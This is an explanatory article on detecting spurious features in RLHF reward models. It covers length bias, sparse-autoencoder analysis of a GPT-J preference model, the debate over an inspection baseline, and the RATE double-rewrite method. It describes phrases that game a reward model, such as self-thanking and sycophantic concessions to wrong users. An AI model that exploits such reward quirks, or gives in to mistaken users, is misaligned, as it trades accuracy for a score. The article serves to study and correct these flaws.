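# Evaluating methods for finding spurious features that reward models learn

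## Reward models, spurious features and the two steps of finding them

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that get high rewards. The reward model grades responses in place of people because nobody can grade every response the language model writes during training.

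A reward model learns only from examples. If the responses people preferred also tended to be longer, more polite or full of lists, the model can learn to reward those traits as well as the quality people had in mind. A spurious feature is an attribute that raises or lowers the reward without making the response better or worse. Researchers look for such features in several ways, and they disagree about whether it helps to look inside the network or whether reading and editing scored responses is enough.

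### From a language model to a single score

The last layer of a language model turns a vector, called the final hidden state, into one number for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has a single output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the new layer takes as input the final hidden state at the last token, after the network has processed the whole response. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was built this way from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters, and was trained with one pass through a set of human preferences.

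Each training example holds a prompt $x$, the response $y^+$ that people preferred and the response $y^-$ that they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A tie in the scores gives 50%, a lead of one point 73%, a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising

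$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally and shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. The formula has no term for why somebody preferred a response. Any feature that helps separate preferred responses from rejected ones lowers the loss, whether it is a correct proof or an exclamation mark.

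The loss also depends only on differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning alone, and a recipe that scores 3.2 is not necessarily better than legal advice that scores 1.1. A search for spurious features therefore has to compare responses to the same prompt. If responses to different prompts are pooled, those with code might score high only because prompts that ask for code have higher rewards overall.

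Developers use the finished score in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling they generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning they update the language model to earn more reward, minus a penalty for drifting from where it started. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution to that penalised problem, in which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty:

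$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Small quirks matter because of the exponential. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value in one of their experiments, if one response earns 0.1 more reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows to about 148 times what it was at the start. Real training moves toward this optimum but doesn't reach it.

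### Two claims in one definition

A spurious feature is an attribute that changes the reward but that people do not want. Only tests of the reward model can show whether an attribute changes the reward, and these tests provide no evidence about whether people want it.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) measure the reward model's preferences separately from those of an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater. They take pairs of responses that differ mainly in an attribute $A$. $R(A)$ is the average difference in reward between the version with the attribute and the version without it, and $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the attribute. They call $A$ a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. This standard is demanding because the attribute must make responses worse according to the judge. Lamparth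 and colleagues use a more neutral standard, under which a feature is spurious if the true reward, on average, does not depend on it once the prompt and the response's other features are fixed.

Nobody can observe the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, from human raters, questions with known correct answers, or a judge that has been checked for agreement with people.

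### Length

Length is the oldest and best-studied case, and it shows that a reward model can favour a feature much more strongly than its training data does. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, labelled by people), Stack (technical answers, labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). They sampled eight responses per prompt and correlated length with reward. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. In the training data, always picking the longer response would have matched the labels 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, respectively.

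Reinforcement learning then made responses longer, and on WebGPT the average grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared only responses of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close a response was to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% with the length formula and 63% with the reward model. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes the same strong correlation between length and reward in 4,000 responses scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

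So these reward models gave longer responses higher scores, but it is harder to say whether people wanted the length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which tries to remove the bias, concedes that people often favour detailed answers, which run longer, and leaves open whether the right correlation between length and reward is zero. A result from Singhal and colleagues also makes this hard to judge. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula won 56% with shorter responses, so the training had evidently changed something besides length.

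A cleaner test holds quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school maths problems to measure how often a reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with a concise correct answer and then with a wordy version of it. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but picked it at a high rate when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, now give correct answers lower scores for being long, sometimes so much lower that a concise wrong answer scores higher. It was fair to say in 2023 that reward models prefer long answers, but that is a poor guess about a current model.

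Crude corrections can cause new problems. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward during training, responses got shorter as intended, but the language model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Much of the evidence on length is correlational, and an invented example shows what can go wrong with that. Suppose a prompt asks how to descale a kettle, which takes four steps, and suppose a reward model gives one point for each step the response covers, minus a constant 0.5. It pays no attention to length. Six responses come back:

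| Response | Words | Steps covered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 45 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 60 | 2 | 1.5 |
| D | 90 | 3 | 2.5 |
| E | 110 | 4 | 3.5 |
| F | 145 | 4 | 3.5 |

The three longer responses have an average reward of 3.17, and the three shorter ones 1.17. Length and reward correlate at 0.95, higher than any correlation Singhal and colleagues measured. Someone who saw only the words and the rewards would report a severe length bias.

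Padding response B to 110 words by restating its two steps leaves the reward at 1.5. Adding a third step in seven words instead raises it to 2.5. The longer responses scored well because they were more complete, which is what people asked for, so length correlated with reward even though the reward model had no length bias.

This happens outside toy examples. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) warn that comparing average rewards with and without an attribute can show a large effect even when the reward model does not respond to that attribute at all. They suspect that much of the reported length bias is an artefact of this kind. The edit must also change only the attribute being tested. If padding response B had also added a third step, the reward would have risen and seemed to confirm a false guess. This is why Reber and colleagues focus on estimating effects from imperfect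 edits.

### Proposing and testing

A method for finding spurious features must propose a hypothesis, such as "this model rewards responses that end by thanking the user", and then test it by changing that attribute and measuring how the reward changes. A method can do one of these steps well and fail at the other. Testing a list of fifty known biases with careful edits will never reveal a bias that isn't on the list. A search that proposes new hypotheses but doesn't test them with edits will return many attributes that correlate with reward but don't affect it.

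The simplest way to do both is the inspection baseline, which needs no access to the network's internals:

1. Sample several responses to each of many prompts and score them all.
2. Read the high and low scorers side by side, prompt by prompt, paying special attention to responses whose score seems undeserved.
3. Write down a guess that is specific enough to be wrong.
4. Take responses that played no part in the guess, add or remove the attribute while leaving the rest alone, and score them again.
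5. Average the differences in reward. If they hold up, ask people or a judge whether the edit made the responses better.
6. Refine the guess, or drop it.

A person can check one suspicion this way in an afternoon. A language model can also do the reading and editing, and Wang and colleagues automate the whole process. The second step is the weak spot because readers tend to miss what they aren't prepared to notice, and an attribute that appears in one response out of a thousand may never come up.

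OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where the baseline was only half done. OpenAI's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and puzzled users and employees supplied the hypothesis. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without these words. It found that a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the goblin outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Comparing within a task was right, and the result is good evidence, but the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in general, which the signal was supposed to favour. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same output and scoring it again would have separated the effect of the word from that of general playfulness.

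### What a sparse autoencoder adds

Instead of reading responses, researchers can examine the network itself. As a reward model processes text, each layer produces a vector of activations for each token. Individual entries are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few parts, in the hope that each part corresponds to one recognisable concept.

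Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the standard version. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ entries, an encoder computes the strength of each of $F$ SAE features, with $F$ much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ per feature, each scaled by that feature's strength:

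$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

The training loss has one term for rebuilding badly and one for using too many features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. A common variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ strongest features for each input. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model from 2024. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and one responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million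 tokens.

Training produces features as numbers, without labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to label them. Researchers show a language model some texts that activate a feature strongly and some that do not, and ask what the strongly activating texts have in common. They then check whether that description predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

An SAE helps with the proposing step because it supplies a list of candidate features that nobody had to think of. A researcher can rank thousands of features by how much they affect the reward and read the texts that activate the top ones. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are strong at discovering concepts a researcher could not have specified beforehand, and that their poor results against simpler methods come from tasks where the concept was given at the start.

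Researchers test an SAE feature by ablation. They set the feature's strength to zero, which amounts to subtracting $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activations, then run the rest of the network and compare the new reward with the old. If the SAE is applied to the vector that the reward layer takes as input, and that layer has weights $\mathbf{w}$, the reward changes by exactly $-f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$, so no second run is needed. SAE features can also help to check an edit to the text by showing which other features it switched on or off. The first SAE study of a preference model, in 2024, relied on both ablation and hand-written edits.

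However, ablation shows only that a unit inside the network affects the reward. The attribute named in the unit's label may not affect it, because the label is a guess from examples and may describe something that merely accompanies the real trigger, as length accompanied completeness in the kettle responses. Researchers still have to edit a response and score it again before they can turn an SAE result into a claim about responses. The inspection baseline already includes that step, so if SAEs are to be worth the extra effort, most of the gain has to come from better hypotheses.

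## A 2024 sparse autoencoder study of a preference model, and the objection to it

For the blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs Smith and Jannik Brinkmann (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a preference model (the older name for a reward model). Smith used the autoencoders to write short phrases that raise the reward of a plain factual answer without improving the answer. A commenter asked whether somebody could have found the same phrases by reading scored examples and trying a few edits.

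In an earlier attempt to study rewards with SAEs, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned small Pythia language models (70 to 410 million parameters) with RLHF in 2023 and had GPT-4 describe the SAE features they found in the result. In one experiment, which rewarded positive sentiment about films, 21 of 50 descriptions for the tuned model mentioned opinions or reviews of films, but so did 13 of 50 for the untuned one. All the sample texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 could hardly distinguish a feature for negative opinions from one for negative film reviews. The follow-up paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), trained probes on SAE outputs to predict the feedback a response would have received. Both studies examine what a language model learned from its reward, whereas Smith and Brinkmann examined the network that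 computes the reward.

### From 32,000 SAE features to a shortlist

Smith and Brinkmann used an open-source reward model built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. It was trained on Anthropic's HH data, roughly 160,000 pairs of responses in which people marked the more helpful or more harmless one. Brinkmann trained six SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The SAEs covered layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20 and were trained on 125 million tokens of web text and HH conversations. Those on the later layers had features that were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less accurately. SAEs assume that activations break down into a few separate parts, and Smith suspected that this may not be true of a reward model's late activations.

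The six SAEs have nearly 200,000 features, too many to examine one by one, so Smith and Brinkmann narrowed the search twice. They first dropped the longest conversations, scored the rest, and kept a little over 1% of the data: the 2,000 pairs with the largest gap in reward between the response people had chosen and the one they had rejected. Large gaps are a sensible place to look for strong effects, but Smith concedes that the filter will have hidden many features that matter elsewhere. The filter also doesn't single out undeserved scores. A pair can have a large gap because one response is excellent and the other is abusive, and such a pair provides little evidence about spurious features.

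The second step was to rank the features by their effect on the reward. The direct way is to ablate each feature and rerun the network. For an SAE on the last vector before the reward layer, a single multiplication gives a feature's effect. But these SAEs were in the middle of the network, followed by many nonlinear layers, so testing 32,000 features would have taken 32,000 runs for every batch of text.

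Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. Write $r(\mathbf{f})$ for the reward as a function of the strengths of all the features at one layer. The true effect of feature $i$ is the reward as it stands minus the reward with $f_i$ set to zero. If the reward were a straight line in $f_i$, that difference would equal the feature's strength times the slope:

$$\Delta_i \approx f_i \, \frac{\partial r}{\partial f_i}$$

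Training uses a backward pass to calculate how to adjust the weights. A single backward pass also gives the slope for every feature at every token, so one forward and one backward pass can substitute for tens of thousands of runs.

Attribution patching estimates a feature's effect by multiplying its strength by the slope of the reward, which can be inaccurate because rewards aren't linear. For example, a hypothetical swearing feature of strength $f$ might lower the reward by $3(1-e^{-f})$ points. At a strength of 4, it lowers the reward by 2.95 points, but the curve is nearly flat there. Strength times slope gives only 0.22, so attribution patching would rank a very important feature as trivial.

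Smith and Brinkmann reduced this error with integrated gradients, which measures the slope at several points between zero and full strength and averages the results. With four steps, the number they used, the estimate is

$$\Delta_i \approx f_i \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \left.\frac{\partial r}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{4}\mathbf{f}}$$

In the swearing example this gives 1.71 points, which is well short of 2.95 but enough to rank the feature near the top, and they needed only a ranking. They took the 300 features out of 32,000 with the largest estimates, ablated them one at a time and kept those with the largest measured effects. Ablating all 32,000 would have taken about 100 times as much compute. Every effect they interpreted was therefore measured by ablation, though they may have missed features whose estimates were badly off.

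### What raised and lowered the reward

Smith then read the texts where each surviving feature mattered most, guessed what activated it, and wrote short responses to test the guess.

One feature in layer 12 responded to the word "know" after "I don't". In one HH pair, the response that people preferred contained this phrase, and ablating the feature raised its reward from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response did not activate the feature, and its reward did not change. Smith also tested responses he wrote himself. "I don't know" alone scored −7.19, lower than both "Paris is the capital of France" and a "yo mama" joke. Ablation raised the reward wherever the feature was active, but it did not remove the whole penalty. Part of the remaining penalty came from missing punctuation, since versions of the response with punctuation scored higher.

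The reward model also gave lower scores to repeated text. Smith compared exact repeats of an earlier answer with paraphrases of it, using five questions, such as who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four paraphrases of each answer. Ablating the feature had the largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on unrelated control responses, as one would hope if the label is right. But a single feature did not cover repetition. A second feature responded to punctuation after repeated text, and in his first example Smith had to ablate both to bring the scores of most of the acceptable answers level.

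The directions of these two features had a cosine similarity of 0.14, which is about nine times the typical value for two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. SAEs often divide one concept among several features in this way, which researchers call feature splitting. The effect of any one feature is then an underestimate of the effect of the attribute.

URLs were worse in this respect. Separate features responded to the "://" after "https", to the slash after ".com" and to other fragments, and all of them lowered the reward. A response with made-up URLs scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris, even with the top five URL features ablated together. A fabricated link can do more harm than an irrelevant fact, and a rater who keeps finding dead links has good reason to mark them down, so this is less clearly misalignment than Smith and Brinkmann say. The test should have scored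 a response with and without a correct, useful link.

Two of the findings involved text that raised the reward, and these are easier to call spurious. The first started from a feature for "No problem!" that was active only if "Thank you" came before it. Adding "Thank you" to the sentence "France's capital is Paris" raised the reward, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" raised it a great deal. Four features were involved: one for the thanks, two for parts of the reply and one for the punctuation after the thanks. Nobody wants a chatbot to thank itself and reply to its own thanks, so calling this effect spurious doesn't require a panel of raters. Smith tried the phrase before and after the answer, and with the answer worded in two ways. Ablating the four features lowered the reward considerably, but only in two of the variants did it fall back to the reward for the answer alone.

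The other was a concession, in which the assistant told the user that they were right and it was wrong. This response earned much more reward than the plain answer on the Paris question and on questions about who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, which mammal is largest and how many planets there are. When Smith ablated three features, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right", the reward fell but stayed above that of the plain answer. This is the most worrying of the five findings, because training a language model on such a reward encourages it to give in to mistaken users.

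Finally, Smith combined the phrases into one response that scored very well but was obviously bad. He calls such responses jailbreaks, meaning that they get a higher reward than their quality justifies.

### What the failures say about the method

Ablating the features that responded to film titles and the names of famous people had a large effect, but Smith could not write a response that exploited them. He came to think that they belonged to a group of features for items in a list, as the URL features may have, but he did not test this by editing lists. If he was right, the labels "film titles" and "famous people" were wrong, and only his failure to write such a response gave him a reason to doubt them.

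Smith reports that a couple of hours' work with ablation did not explain all of the difference in reward for the cases he tried. There are several possible reasons, and the study can't separate them. The attribute may have been spread over more features than he ablated. The SAEs may have missed part of it, since they never reconstruct the activations perfectly. The hand-written responses may have differed in ways unrelated to the attribute. He also ablated features in only one layer at a time, and later layers can often recover what was removed through another route.

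The objection limits the claim that the SAE explains why the phrases change the reward. It doesn't undermine the claim that they change it, because the evidence for that is the edited text and its score.

The examples also give a lopsided picture of the reward model, because Smith chose features that looked interesting enough to write prompts for. He notes that many others appeared to track things people do want, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar.

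### The objection

The commenter asked whether Smith would have found the same explanations by looking at the same filtered pairs and their scores and tinkering with prompts in the same way. This is the inspection baseline. The commenter added that people at AI labs certainly use it already and had found strong spurious features with it, including length. Smith first answered by describing how to add SAE features to such a search. The commenter replied that the baseline involves no SAE, and that what people learn from it is already enough to improve the training data.

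The findings give the objection some force, because all five are short strings or simple habits that anyone reading the response can see. Another commenter, gwern, called them very superficial and asked whether SAEs can only pick up simple features or whether preference learning is "really just that dumb". Either answer favors the baseline. If SAEs mostly find surface phrases, a reader could find them without SAEs, and if the reward model mostly responds to surface phrases, a reader would miss little of what it learned.

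How likely a reader was to come across each one depends on how common it was. The writer and programmer who posts as nostalgebraist counted two of the strings in the training part of the HH data:

| String | Only in the preferred response | Only in the rejected response | Share of these in the rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% |

In a random sample of 2,000 pairs, about 14 would have a URL in just one of the two responses, and in about 12 of those it would be in the rejected response. An attentive reader could spot that pattern. Only about five pairs would have "I don't know" in just one response, split three to two, so no reader would see a pattern in the human labels. A reader would have to notice it from the rewards, which is hard because a response that scores low for saying "I don't know" usually has other faults too.

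"Thank you. No problem!" is even harder to find by reading high-scoring responses, because it may not appear in the data. As far as Smith knew, though he had not checked, the assistant never said both parts in the HH data; users thanked it and it replied. The SAE had separate features for the parts, and once Smith knew that each raised the reward, he could combine them. A reader might have had the same idea after seeing a few polite replies with high scores, but this is the finding where the SAE most plausibly helped.

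### The reply: isolating an effect

Logan Riggs Smith thought SAE features could beat the baseline because they help people come up with hypotheses and because they isolate the effect of an existing hypothesis.

When asked how well the method would find spurious features across a large dataset without a starting hypothesis, he said he had low expectations for the current implementation because it had not found all the features that affect the reward. He thought more compute, more data and better SAEs might improve it. The post says the search is easy and takes few resources "if you have a hypothesis". The researcher writes examples and counterexamples, runs attribution patching on both, and looks for features that affect only the examples. For researchers without a hypothesis, the post recommends running attribution patching on a single response and discarding the features that are active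 on nearly all text, in the hope that the remaining features will suggest one.

The defence therefore relied on the second reason, that SAEs can help researchers test a hypothesis rather than discover one. An edit rarely changes only one thing. In Smith's example, a researcher shortens a response to test for length bias and also removes the full stop at the end. An SAE can help by listing the features active before and after the edit. If the researcher already knows which features affect the reward, any of these that appear or vanish but aren't part of the hypothesis are a warning that something else may have changed the reward.

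One way to make this precise is to split the change in reward from an edit into three parts, where $T$ is the set of features that belong to the attribute being tested and $\delta_i$ is the change in reward due to feature $i$ at one layer:

$$r(y') - r(y) = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in T} \delta_i}_{\text{intended}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \notin T} \delta_i}_{\text{side effects}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

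Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting "Thank you. No problem!" lowers the reward by 3.0 points. The SAE attributes 1.8 points to features for thanks and 0.4 to lost punctuation, and leaves 0.8 unexplained. The researcher has learned that punctuation contributed, which is useful, but the unexplained 0.8 could come from the thanks, the punctuation or something the SAE has no feature for. Even if it comes only from the thanks or the punctuation, the thanks could account for anywhere from 1.8 to 2.6 points.

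The check is less useful when the unexplained part is large, as it often was in Smith and Brinkmann's own cases. A clean list of switched-on features therefore doesn't prove that an edit was pure, though a list can show that an edit was impure. Smith recommends checking several layers, but warns that SAEs on neighbouring layers contain near-duplicates of the same feature, so adding up effects across layers counts some of them twice.

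The study has an example for each side. Smith compared the rewards of similar responses, without using the SAE, and noticed that punctuation was confounding the "I don't know" test. In the test of repeated text, however, he searched for more features and found one that responded to punctuation after a repeat. He would have had little reason to suspect this from the rewards alone.

Ablating a feature for the exclamation mark has no exact equivalent in text. An editor can delete the mark or replace it with a full stop, and the two edits may give different rewards. Neither side solved this problem, which Smith and Brinkmann list among the questions for future work.

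### Prompts unlike the training data

nostalgebraist's counts served a different argument. They make it easy to see where the reward model got its dislike of URLs, but they also show that the rule "URLs are bad" gives the wrong answer for 199 pairs. What did the reward model do with those? It might simply have got them wrong. The URL features might have been active while other features outweighed them. Or the URL features might have been quiet on those pairs, in which case "URL" was too crude a label and the real trigger had further conditions. Nobody in the discussion looked.

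Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a string were the only difference between the two responses, the reward gap with the lowest loss would be the logarithm of the ratio of the counts, which is 1.55 points for "https://" and 0.33 for "I don't know". In the HH pair that Smith examined, ablating the "I don't know" feature changed the reward by 1.23 points, nearly four times the gap calculated from the counts. He picked that example because the effect was large, and the feature may respond to more than the exact phrase, so this doesn't prove that the reward model exaggerates the pattern in its data. It would be worth measuring the effect over all 395 pairs.

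The main worry was that the hand-written responses were unrealistic. A chatbot trained on HH conversations would not answer a geography question by thanking itself. nostalgebraist suggested that the reward model may give more sensible scores to responses a chatbot might really produce, using cues that Smith's artificial examples lacked. The tests would then show that it scores unfamiliar text badly, not that it applies crude rules to ordinary text. Smith agreed that this was the most likely explanation for the results on thanking. He attributed the other results more to the reward model, which he called "pretty bad", and to inconsistent labels in the HH data. On the roughly 136,000 pairs it was trained on, the reward model scored the preferred response an average of 1.36 points higher, which corresponds to only 80% confidence under the formula.

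Whether unfamiliar text matters depends on how the reward is used. Best-of-N sampling scores only what the language model already writes, so a phrase it never writes does no harm. Reinforcement learning is less safe because it can make a rare phrase common. If the starting model produces a phrase once in a billion responses and the phrase adds 3 points to the reward, then with a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the phrase's relative probability by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Training can't reinforce a phrase that is never sampled, so it may never reach that policy, but it can get there in small steps if each piece of the phrase also raises the reward, as the pieces did here. One commenter concluded that language models must stay close to where they started, because they will otherwise reach optima that nobody intended.

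The best case for the SAE is the finding that a reader of scored examples was least likely to make, because the text hardly ever occurs. That rarity also makes it the finding least likely to matter in ordinary use.

### The comparison that would have settled it

An experiment could answer the commenter's question. Two groups would get the same reward model, the same 2,000 pairs with their rewards, and the same number of hours. Both could edit any response and score it again, but only one group would have the SAEs. Each group would submit a list of attributes. A third party would then test each attribute by editing fresh responses of the kind a chatbot writes, and ask raters whether the edits made the responses better. The better method would be the one that found more confirmed spurious features, or important ones that the other group missed. Planted biases would improve the test, because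 the organisers would then also know what both groups had missed.

Smith's claim about isolating effects needs a separate test. Researchers could plant a bias of known size in a preference model, such as half a point for every exclamation mark, and have people estimate its size from edits, with and without the SAE's list of side effects. If the list helps, the estimates made with it should be closer to half a point.

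The resources needed to train the SAEs should also count against the SAE group, since the baseline needs only the ability to score text. Smith writes that he could not have justified the project if Brinkmann had not trained the SAEs.

Neither Smith and Brinkmann nor the commenters ran either test. The post proposes "some sort of baseline" as future work, but the baselines it describes are probes and similar tools trained directly on the reward. These also use the network's internals, so they would not have answered the objection. Smith then moved on to other SAE projects. Later researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods, but on other tasks. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied SAEs to newer reward models.

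## Rewriting a response twice to isolate one attribute

Smith hoped that a list of SAE features would expose the side effects of an edit. In October 2024, Reber and colleagues proposed a way to correct for side effects that only requires scoring text. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), uses a language model to rewrite a response with the attribute changed, then rewrite the result to change it back. The researcher compares the rewards of the two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. If the language model tidies every text it rewrites, both versions are tidy, so the tidying can't explain a difference in reward.

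### Three estimates of one effect

Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it. For each prompt $X$, imagine two versions of the response, $Y(1)$ with the attribute and $Y(0)$ without it, that match in every other respect. The causal effect of the attribute is the average difference in reward between them:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

No dataset contains both versions of a response, so every estimate needs a stand-in for the missing one.

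The effect can also differ between responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it. Removing the useful parts of a good answer may lower its reward more than trying to make a poor answer useful raises that answer's reward. Reber and colleagues therefore report an average effect for each group as well as the overall average. The average for responses that lack the attribute is the relevant one for predicting what reinforcement learning might add to a chatbot's responses.

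The crudest estimate is the mean reward of responses with the attribute minus the mean reward of those without it. This raw difference includes the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups, as in the kettle example.

A better estimate compares each original with one rewrite. Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ denote the rewriter's attempt to give response $y$ the attribute value $w$, with the prompt omitted from the notation. The estimate is $R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ for a response that has the attribute and $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y)$ for one that lacks it. The topic and most of the content stay fixed, but only one of the two texts has passed through the rewriter.

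RATE replaces the original with a second rewrite that restores the first value of the attribute:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{RATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big(R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i,0))\Big) + \sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big(R(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0))\Big)\right]$$

Suppose a reward model gives most responses 3.0 points, adds 0.5 if the response ends by complimenting the user, and subtracts 1.5 if it has typos. In the data, the responses with a compliment have typos and the others don't. The rewriter adds or removes the compliment as instructed, but it also fixes any typos.

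| Starting response | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment, typos | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0 | 3.5 − 3.0 = +0.5 |
| No compliment, clean | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 − 3.0 = +0.5 | 3.5 − 3.0 = +0.5 |

The raw difference is −1.0. If the groups are equally large, the single-rewrite estimate averages −0.25. A researcher using either number would conclude that the reward model penalises flattery, when it rewards it. Two rewrites give the correct +0.5 for both groups.

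The single rewrite fails here because all the typos are in one group. If both groups had typos, fixing them would lower one group's estimate by 1.5 and raise the other's by 1.5, and the average would be correct.

### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution whether it is adding the attribute or removing it. It can make different mistakes each time, as long as neither direction attracts more of them. The second is that the attribute and the side effects contribute separately to the reward:

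$$R = A(W, Z) + B(\xi)$$

Here $Z$ stands for everything the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ for everything it may disturb. Write $\xi_1$ for the side effects in the rewrite that has the attribute and $\xi_0$ for those in the rewrite that lacks it. The difference in reward is then

$$A(1,Z) - A(0,Z) + B(\xi_1) - B(\xi_0).$$

Since $\xi_1$ and $\xi_0$ come from the same distribution, the last two terms average to zero and leave the effect of the attribute.

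The first assumption also requires the second rewrite to have the same side effects as the first, even though it starts from text that the rewriter has already altered. Fixing typos easily meets this requirement, because a text without typos stays that way when it is rewritten again.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter and told it to change only the attribute. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

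The RATE paper first tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward, which it should not. It adds typos only to reviews that start with a vowel, and raises the share of misspelt words step by step. The reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, gives one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites the review to remove the initial vowel, then rewrites the result to restore it. It also corrects the spelling without being asked, and both rewrites score −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the raw difference and the single-rewrite estimate become more negative as the typos increase, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, stays near zero.

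GPT-4o did not always correct every error. In another sample review, both rewrites had a corrected first sentence but kept the typos in the rest. RATE also works in this case, because it only requires the two rewrites to match.

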